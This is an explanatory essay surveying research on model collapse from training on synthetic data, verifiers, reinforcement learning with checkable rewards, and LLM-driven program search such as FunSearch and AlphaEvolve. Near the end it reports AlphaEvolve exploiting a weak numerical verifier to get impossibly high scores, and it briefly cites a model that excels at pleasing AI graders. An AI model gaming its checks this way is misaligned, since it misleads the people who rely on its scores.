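*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* gives an example of how text changed over successive generations of models. Given a passage on the design of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but recognisable paragraph on church architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Nearly all text-generating models tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers penalised repeated phrases to rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse. With the penalty, the later models did even worse.

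The model was tiny by current standards, which limits how far the results generalise. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, so some of the lost variety may come from beam search and not from training the model repeatedly on its own output.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

In these chains, each generation's text mostly replaced the earlier text. A developer has no obvious reason to do that, since the earlier text is still available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared chains that replace the data with chains that add each new batch to everything earlier, including the original data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every generation when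 they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round supplies *n* data points whose values carry random noise of variance σ². For the *k*th model in the chain, counting the one trained on real data as the first, the expected error is

- with replacement: σ²*d* / (*n* − *d* − 1) × *k*;
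- with accumulation: σ²*d* / (*n* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the model in proportion to that share. The error depends on the square of the shift, so the batch adds only 1/*i*² to the sum.

Accumulation also increases the amount of training data, which might have been the real cause. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme, in which each model trains only on synthetic data but gets as much data as it would under accumulation. The table gives each scheme's error as a multiple of the first model's error.

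| Training data for each model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 | None |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

More data slows the decline, but it stops only if the original data is kept. The same pattern held when language models were tested with the growing synthetic set. It held less well for images, where one type of model trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse as data accumulated. The faces it generated kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

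This reply refutes the idea that models must decay once their own text gets into the training data, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that they stagnate. In the regression formula, the first model, trained only on real data, is the best, and every later one is somewhat worse. A system that only accumulates its own unselected output will not collapse, but it has no way to improve.

### Adding a verifier

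Selection can provide one. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a linear algebra task whose answers can be checked exactly. The model's default answer was within 1% of the correct value for about 20% of the test matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct 60% of the time, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was correct only 19% of the time. The model generated correct answers far more often than its probabilities identified them, which is Poincaré's distinction between combining and choosing.

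They then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, did worse than the first model. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers before training, accuracy nearly doubled.

The checker need not be perfect. Suppose it keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, and the model's answers are wrong with probability *p*. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple yes-or-no task with unlimited synthetic data, the next model learns the task perfectly if *p* is below

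*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns exactly the wrong answers if *p* is above it. The threshold is the point at which the surviving data contain as many wrong answers as right ones. With no checking, ψ equals φ and the model can tolerate errors in up to half its data. A checker that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the limit to 80%. Real tasks with limited data show a gradual change and not a sudden switch.

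None of this violates the data processing inequality, which applies to anything computed from the existing data alone. A verifier's verdicts come from outside that data, and each can add at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers relies on the same source of information.

The outside source also limits how far a model can improve. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, filtered by an external verifier. The digits became about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while the output degenerated without the filter. But their analysis of linear regression shows that repeated retraining with a verifier eventually converges to the verifier's own estimate, and a stricter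 verifier changes only how fast this happens. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Human raters and other language models impose this kind of limit when they act as verifiers. AlphaGo Zero did not face it because the rules of Go determine the winner without bias.

A model that does a task better is not always better at judging the results. In a news-summary task, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 choose among summaries written by the weaker Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were hardly more useful for training than random ones. Llama-2's own choices did produce an improved model. Feng and colleagues point out that this was not pure self-improvement, because Llama-2 was choosing from summaries of many news articles it had not seen in training. Those articles, rather than the summaries, supplied new information.

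*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) finds that stricter checking can make the next model worse when training updates only some of its parameters, as developers often do to save computing power. This is because strict checking leaves fewer examples to learn from. The paper also finds that a moderate amount of random noise in the generated answers can help. If a model always gives its best guess, the answers that pass verification are mostly ones it already gets right, whereas some noisier answers are closer to the truth than its best guess would be. This is blind variation and selective retention applied to regression, and it has the same trade-off, because too much noise makes the result worse again.

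*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that after a language model was trained on accumulated synthetic problems in school mathematics, several of its strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones such as algebra got worse, a change that an average score could hide. The researchers then had models write new problems aimed at their own weaknesses, and a stronger outside model checked the answers. For one model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. The gain is small and was achieved with a stronger model checking the answers, so the result is evidence that models can improve inexpensively under supervision, but only weak evidence that they can improve beyond what any existing system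 can do.

### How much outside data is enough

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how much human data a mixed training set needs. Xie and Hu (2026) take a pessimistic view in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a collapsed model has almost no chance of recovery. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real data is mixed with synthetic data. A developer who has kept the original data can train a new model from it, so the difficulty of recovery matters less in practice than it seems to.

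In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives both natural and synthetic data in every round and cannot tell them apart. They find a threshold where the synthetic share, α, is one half. When the learner estimates an average by weighting all the data equally, the error (as a variance) falls in proportion to 1/*t* over *t* rounds if α is at most 1/2, but only as 1/*t*^(2(1−α)) if α is higher. Halving the error takes about twice as many rounds at a synthetic share of 50%, and 32 times as many at 90%. At 100% the error never falls, and its limit is again π²/6. When the task is to sort items into classes, ordinary training can stop improving altogether once α passes one half. Amin and colleagues also construct other learning methods that succeed at any level of contamination, although they ignore how much computing these would need.

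*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier estimates of how much human data is needed were too low, because their measure of error barely changes when rare outcomes are lost from a very large set of possible outcomes. One of its conditions for preventing collapse is that the ratio of human to synthetic data, multiplied by the probability of the rarest outcome, must exceed the training error. For example, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million and training can misjudge a probability by one in 100,000, there must be more than ten human items for every synthetic one.

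Their suggested rule for high accuracy is much more demanding, since the ratio of human to synthetic data must grow faster than the number of possible outcomes raised to the power 2.5. Taken literally, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require over 500 billion human tokens for each synthetic one, which no developer could supply. But their theorem gives only a sufficient condition for keeping a chain stable, so a chain with less human data might also be stable.

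Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study groups of models that learn from one another. They show that errors stay under control if every model has a direct or indirect path to a reliable source, which can be natural data or a model that has stopped changing. In some statistical work, a program first picks the few variables worth using. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that accumulating data does not automatically protect this step. They used a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements and only 71 observations. If synthetic labels cause the program to discard a relevant gene, later fitting cannot restore it.

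Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a chain has collapsed when its error grows without limit. Wu and colleagues say it has collapsed when its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. Suppose a learner estimates an average from one natural batch and 99 synthetic ones. Its error is 1.63 times what it would be with the natural batch alone, so by Gerstgrasser's definition it is on course to avoid collapse. A hundred natural batches would have cut the error to a hundredth of the single batch's error, so by Wu's definition it has collapsed badly. Gerstgrasser's definition is about whether synthetic data do harm, and Wu's is about whether they can replace natural data.

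Nearly all of these proofs concern averages, regression lines or lists of probabilities. They help identify which conditions matter, but they don't establish what percentage of a large language model's training data can safely be model-generated.

### Human text, human ideas and contact with the world

People who cite model collapse as evidence that AI needs human creativity often confuse three possible needs: more text written by people, new ideas, and new information from the world, whether people or machines collect it.

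Most human text contains no new idea. A new football report or hotel review can still help a model represent ordinary language accurately. In the bell-curve example, a few more draws from the original distribution in every round would keep the chain stable, even though they add no information from outside that distribution. In the *Nature* experiment, the 10% of original text that nearly prevented collapse was not even fresh, because the first model had already trained on it.

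The stabilising data can come from models as well as people. Marchi and colleagues say in a footnote that by "human data" they mean data from any fixed external source. In the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two much larger language models, wrote the "real" stories that kept the chains stable. These larger models had learned from human writing, so the stories still depended indirectly on human input, but nobody had to write new ones.

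Contact with the world is harder to replace, because processing old text cannot settle facts that the text leaves open. But new observations can come from sources other than people, such as a thermometer, a laboratory robot, or a computer that runs a program and reports whether it works. The experiments on model collapse therefore support only the claim that a closed loop with no selection and no outside data cannot improve and tends to decay. They do not test whether the outside data must contain new human ideas.

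People filter some of the machine-written text on the public internet, so it is not a closed loop of this kind. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the technical loop, in which models train directly on model output, with a social loop, in which people and institutions decide which machine-written text persists. Someone who asks a chatbot for five drafts and posts the best one is acting as a verifier, though a careless verifier may pass on errors. Much automated text gets no such check.

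### The supply of human text

How soon developers will need substitutes for human text depends on how much of that text exists. The best-known estimate is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues), which the research group Epoch AI first published in 2022 and revised in 2024. The revised version estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The revision moved the central date from 2024 to 2028, partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages were better training material than they had assumed.

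Training sets have grown quickly towards that limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. The third figure is about 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Marchi and colleagues open their 2026 paper by stating that models have already exhausted high-quality human data, but their introduction supports this only with projections that it will happen soon. Once the stock is used up, later models could still train on it, but developers could no longer improve a model simply by adding more text of the same kind.

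Synthetic data already fill part of the gap, though developers publish few exact figures. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists training sources only for the prominent language models whose developers disclose them. Microsoft's unusually specific *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports that synthetic text made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the larger model that had served as its teacher, on some science and mathematics tests. This is the favourable case, because Microsoft carefully selected and checked the synthetic text and combined it with human sources. Synthetic material also enters training data unintentionally. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites the discovery of machine-made images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that developers used to train the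 image generator Stable Diffusion.

AI use may also be reducing how much new writing people publish. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and readers' ratings of the remaining posts did not change much, so ChatGPT displaced more than beginners' questions.

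This is better evidence for the moderate version of the claim than model collapse is. A new programming tool creates problems that aren't covered in older text, and public answers to them used to become training data for everyone. A model can work out some answers by running code, but it first has to learn what people are struggling with. Much of that information is now in private conversations with chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of people's real interactions with AI systems would become increasingly valuable. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of these records.

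## Reinforcement learning with answers a computer can check

A verifier can filter machine-written text, and it can also grade a language model's answers during training so that the model learns from its successes and failures. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), spread after OpenAI used it for its reasoning model o1 in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in 2025. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the right one or run a program against tests.

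### The training loop

One round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question in mathematics.
2. It writes several solutions, often eight, which differ because its choice of tokens is partly random.
3. The verifier gives each solution a mark of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looks like.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less so.

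A common version, GRPO, weights each solution by

(its mark − the group's average mark) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes this as the main obstacle to training on tasks far beyond a model's ability.

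RLVR removes the need for worked solutions at this stage of training. People usually still supply the problems and the correct answers, and the base model has already learned from a great deal of human mathematics and code. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Giving the base model more attempts

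Researchers try to settle this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The tests on programming and problems with images started from models already tuned to follow instructions. The models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the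 original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2,000 olympiad-style problems it was trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems, however, the trained model solved 20, including one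 that its base model had missed.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

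This is good evidence for the sceptic. RLVR seemed to improve the model's choices among solutions it could already produce, and new ways of reasoning came only from an outside teacher. Yue and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could go further because a Go program that starts with random moves still wins some games. A language model that started with random text would practically never be rewarded, so RLVR has to start from a model trained on existing text. Solutions that differ greatly from what that model would write usually fail.

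### What a rare success is worth

Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is right, but someone still has to find that attempt. A person who doesn't know the answer and has no verifier gets little use from a base model that is right once in 1,000 tries.

Reliability also affects which problems a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps in a solution. If a model gets each step right half the time, it has about a 0.1% chance of completing ten steps and about a one-in-a-billion chance of completing thirty. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, these chances rise to about 35% and 4%. The thirty-step problem, which was out of reach for any realistic number of attempts, now takes a few dozen, even if the model has learned no new kind of step.

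Any cutoff for the number of attempts that would show a solution was "already in" the base model is also arbitrary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the solution if *k*, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. Their conclusion covers up to 1,024 attempts, which is reasonable for practical purposes but leaves out the long problems on which sharper steps would matter most.

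### Longer training and tasks the model never solved

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025 with ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, namely puzzles with letters drawn on a grid. Sun and colleagues add that favourable evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell whether the model found a new strategy, and if so how.

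Their own experiment avoids this difficulty. They turned a puzzle game, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of tasks, the program had to accept any tape that contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence.

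Ordinary RLVR failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but this provided enough successes to start from. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

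The model's data contained no human solutions to these puzzles, so it was not recombining them. This counts against the strong version of the claim, although people designed the partial credit that made learning possible. On a harder family of tasks from the same game, the model never produced a fully correct program, even with partial credit. Practice on easier tasks could replace partial credit, but only when those tasks involved a similar kind of pattern matching. Equally difficult practice tasks about comparing numbers did not help.

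Sun and colleagues also tested Boden's three types of creativity, by training a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls:

- **Exploratory:** on harder versions of familiar tasks, success was 50–75% at the next level of difficulty and fell to single digits at the hardest.
- **Combinational:** on several pairings of skills that the model had practised only separately, it rose from near zero to 60–70%.
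- **Transformational:** on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as spotting that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever, it stayed near zero.

### Composing learned skills

The bouncing-ball result suggests that new abilities may come from combining old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it. The functions had meaningless names, so a model could not guess what they did. The model first learned each function separately, then had to predict, without seeing the definitions, the result of applying one to the output of another.

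Reinforcement learning on such pairs taught the model to handle unseen pairs and longer chains. The ability also carried over to making a target number from given numbers, as long as the model already had the basic skills for that task. Training the model to imitate solutions from the same data produced none of these effects. A commentary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), explains that practice on single functions alone did not produce the ability, but adding a small number of two-function problems did. These results also help to explain Yue and colleagues' finding. On single functions, the base model caught up when it had many attempts, but on chains of three or more, the trained model stayed well ahead.

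Later experiments broadly agree that the model needs to have the component skills first and to have some early successes. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a small Llama model that learned the component skills and then practised combining them solved 36.9% of unfamiliar problems, against 10.5% for one that had imitated solutions to combined problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but that after a warm-up on combined examples, reinforcement learning raised it from about 40% to 50%.

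Combining skills seems harder for models in mathematics than in programming. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues think the two fields differ because a programmer can often join two working modules, whereas a mathematical problem that needs two skills may also need a new idea about how to connect them.

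### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what the fall means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost always solve the problem at least once in 256. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike and so reduce its chances on other problems. Most ordinary RLVR training is practice of this kind, so training for longer does not in itself solve the problem. On two mathematics tests, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

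Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for ordinary training, with 6.3% of the base model's solvable problems lost and 5.4% newly solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

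A better test is to change the training. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and scored every failure −1 to push the model away from the solutions it had tried. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A fuller version of their method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems, and on two larger tests the method did little more than match the base model.

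In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the sceptic. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in a system of 11 renamed numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. One group of models learned only the forward method, another learned only the backward method, and a third was shown both.

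All three groups then trained on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The models that started with both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those that started with only one stalled at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards) and never invented the other, although it would have raised their scores. Training did make their existing methods more reliable on longer problems. This fits the composition experiments, in which the model also started with the parts it needed.

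Two papers from November 2026 conclude that RLVR only sharpens existing ability, but that conclusion depends on how their results are interpreted. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a fall equivalent to one problem in 30. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found that training a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. This second result is a small expansion of ability by Yue and colleagues' criterion.

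The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that making existing solutions more likely cannot explain all the gains, but cites evidence that weak planning creates a "coverage wall" on unfamiliar problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers treat preserving rare successes, making good solutions reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, and says that ordinary RLVR serves mainly the second. On present evidence, ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while training designed to find new ones can add new combinations and sometimes enable the model to solve tasks it had never solved. The controlled experiments have not produced a new kind of strategy, but they used small models and short runs, so they do not establish a limit for the far larger systems behind the mathematical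 results of 2026.

### Models that set their own problems

RLVR still uses up human-written problems, because a model learns little from a problem it always solves. Chen and colleagues trained a model on about 7,500 competition problems. After five passes through them, its accuracy on new problems stopped improving at around 72%, though it kept improving on the training problems.

Developers still need a source of original problems, but they can stretch the supply by combining problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems.

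Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems too. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples. When proposing a task, it sees some of its earlier ones and has to write a different one. If the task is to predict the output, the model supplies a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct answer. Tasks whose programs fail to run are discarded. The same model then tries to solve the remaining tasks, and the computer checks its answers.

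The model also earns marks for proposing useful tasks. If its average success rate on a task over several attempts is *r*, the proposal scores

- 0 if *r* is 0 or 1;
- 1 − *r* otherwise.

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves once scores 0.875, one it solves four times scores 0.5, and one it solves every time scores 0. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to the hardest tasks the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

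This training raised the overall scores of Qwen models already specialised in code on standard tests, by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. The 7-billion-parameter code model's average score in mathematics rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only programming tasks. The best 7-billion-parameter version beat earlier models by an average of 1.8 points, even though some of them had been trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

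The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, which uses no human-written problems. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Absolute Zero starts from a model already trained on human examples. People also chose its three types of task and its scoring rule. Still, it shows that a model can improve without people writing new problems for it, and without a stronger model checking its answers, as one did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

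Larger models gained more, but that comparison does not show whether a single model's gains level off as the loop continues. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, the supply of possible programs is unlimited, but the model could still run out of useful tasks if it kept proposing variations on familiar ones. The scoring rule rewards difficulty and does not measure whether training on a task improves performance on anything that matters elsewhere.

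### Tasks without a verifier

All the gains described so far were on tasks that a computer can mark. Even the transfer from programs to mathematics was between two such fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has progressed rapidly on verifiable tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the work. The researchers describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with better models.

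Standard tests may hide such a gap. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, which are also the easiest to train on. They add that benchmarks can also understate ability, because these tests often allow a system little time and money.

Sun and colleagues propose extending RLVR to science and other fields with written marking schemes, simulations and checks on individual steps. An imperfect judge has the same limit that Yi and colleagues found for biased verifiers, because the model learns what the judge rewards. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a possible example in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly,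 but struggles to work out what a user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgment rather than a measurement, and it does not establish that training with verifiers caused the problem.

There is some evidence that open-ended ability is growing too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, gave 12 models released over three years the same task of reproducing a piece of research. Pass-or-fail grading made the ability seem to appear suddenly, but finer grading showed steady progress that had been visible years earlier. The oldest models' attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time. One task cannot show whether the gap is closing, but the result suggests that rejected papers could hide partial progress, and that the border between checkable and open-ended tasks moves as models improve.

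## Language models that search by trial, error and testing

Language models can search for solutions without the parameter changes that reinforcement learning makes. The model proposes a solution, a computer tests it, and the better attempts go into the instructions for the next round. This is the closest that language models come to brute-force search, and several teams have published how many solutions their systems tried before finding anything new.

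### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position, counting 3 and 6 as zero. For *n* = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of the largest possible size. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to *n* = 6. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 of them. The paper puts the number of possibilities at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁷⁶³, too many to search by brute force.

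FunSearch looks for a program that builds a good collection. The researchers wrote most of this program themselves. It goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. They left out only the function that sets the priorities, which FunSearch develops in a loop:

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from a store, favouring short ones with high scores.
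2. A language model sees both, in order of score, and writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the program and counts the lists in the resulting cap set.
4. The new version goes into the store with its score, unless it crashed, ran too long or broke the rule.

The store is divided into separate populations of functions. The system periodically deletes the worse half of these populations and restarts each one with a copy of a good function from another population. This keeps some variety without wasting effort on unpromising functions.

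FunSearch began with a function that gave every list the same priority and ended with a cap set of 512 lists. It generated roughly a million programs. Luck played a large part, since only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. If each run generated a million programs, each success took about 35 million, which is still a tiny fraction of 10⁷⁶³.

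The supplement also reports a test of how much the language model contributed, using a related problem in which the full solution has 3,003 lists. With the model, two of five runs found the full solution, after about two million programs. When random edits replaced the model, every run stalled at least 240 lists short, even after more than 50 million programs. The model therefore guided the search better than random edits did, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it used little information about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas, and the verifier selected among those programs.

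The researchers improved the search further by reading the code FunSearch produced. In one successful function for lists of 12 digits, they noticed that the positions fell into four groups of three, a pattern that its output did not identify. They checked that the solution stayed the same when they rotated the digits within any group, and then had FunSearch look only for solutions with this symmetry. Searching this smaller space allowed it to handle much longer lists. The result raised the proven minimum for the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, although the proven maximum is still 2.756.

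### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. The new system rewrites whole files of code and uses stronger language models, so it needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch used. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. Google has also used the system to speed up the training of its AI models.

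The broadest test is by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, mostly ones that ask for an object with the best possible score. They usually had it write programs that search for the object, so the language model decided where to apply brute force. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One call to the model could set off millions of quick trials, so the system tried far more candidates than it made calls.

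Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Some of the matches were probably already optimal. Most improvements were small, as in the examples below from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), which argues that simpler methods can compete with AlphaEvolve's approach.

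| Problem | Better result | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 |

The best known result is not always clear. The same list credits AlphaEvolve with lowering a bound related to the uncertainty principle from 0.3523 to 0.3521. But Georgiev and colleagues cite a bound of 0.32831 from other mathematicians and an unpublished one of 0.3102. AlphaEvolve later reached 0.321591, which beats the 0.32831 bound but not the unpublished one.

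The system did best when small improvements to a program produced small improvements in the score. It also exploited weak verifiers. In the team's first problem, it proposed highly irregular functions that the numerical integration evaluated incorrectly, which produced impossibly high scores. On a problem whose exact answer is about 1.5675, it reached 1.5080 without hints and about 1.533 with them.

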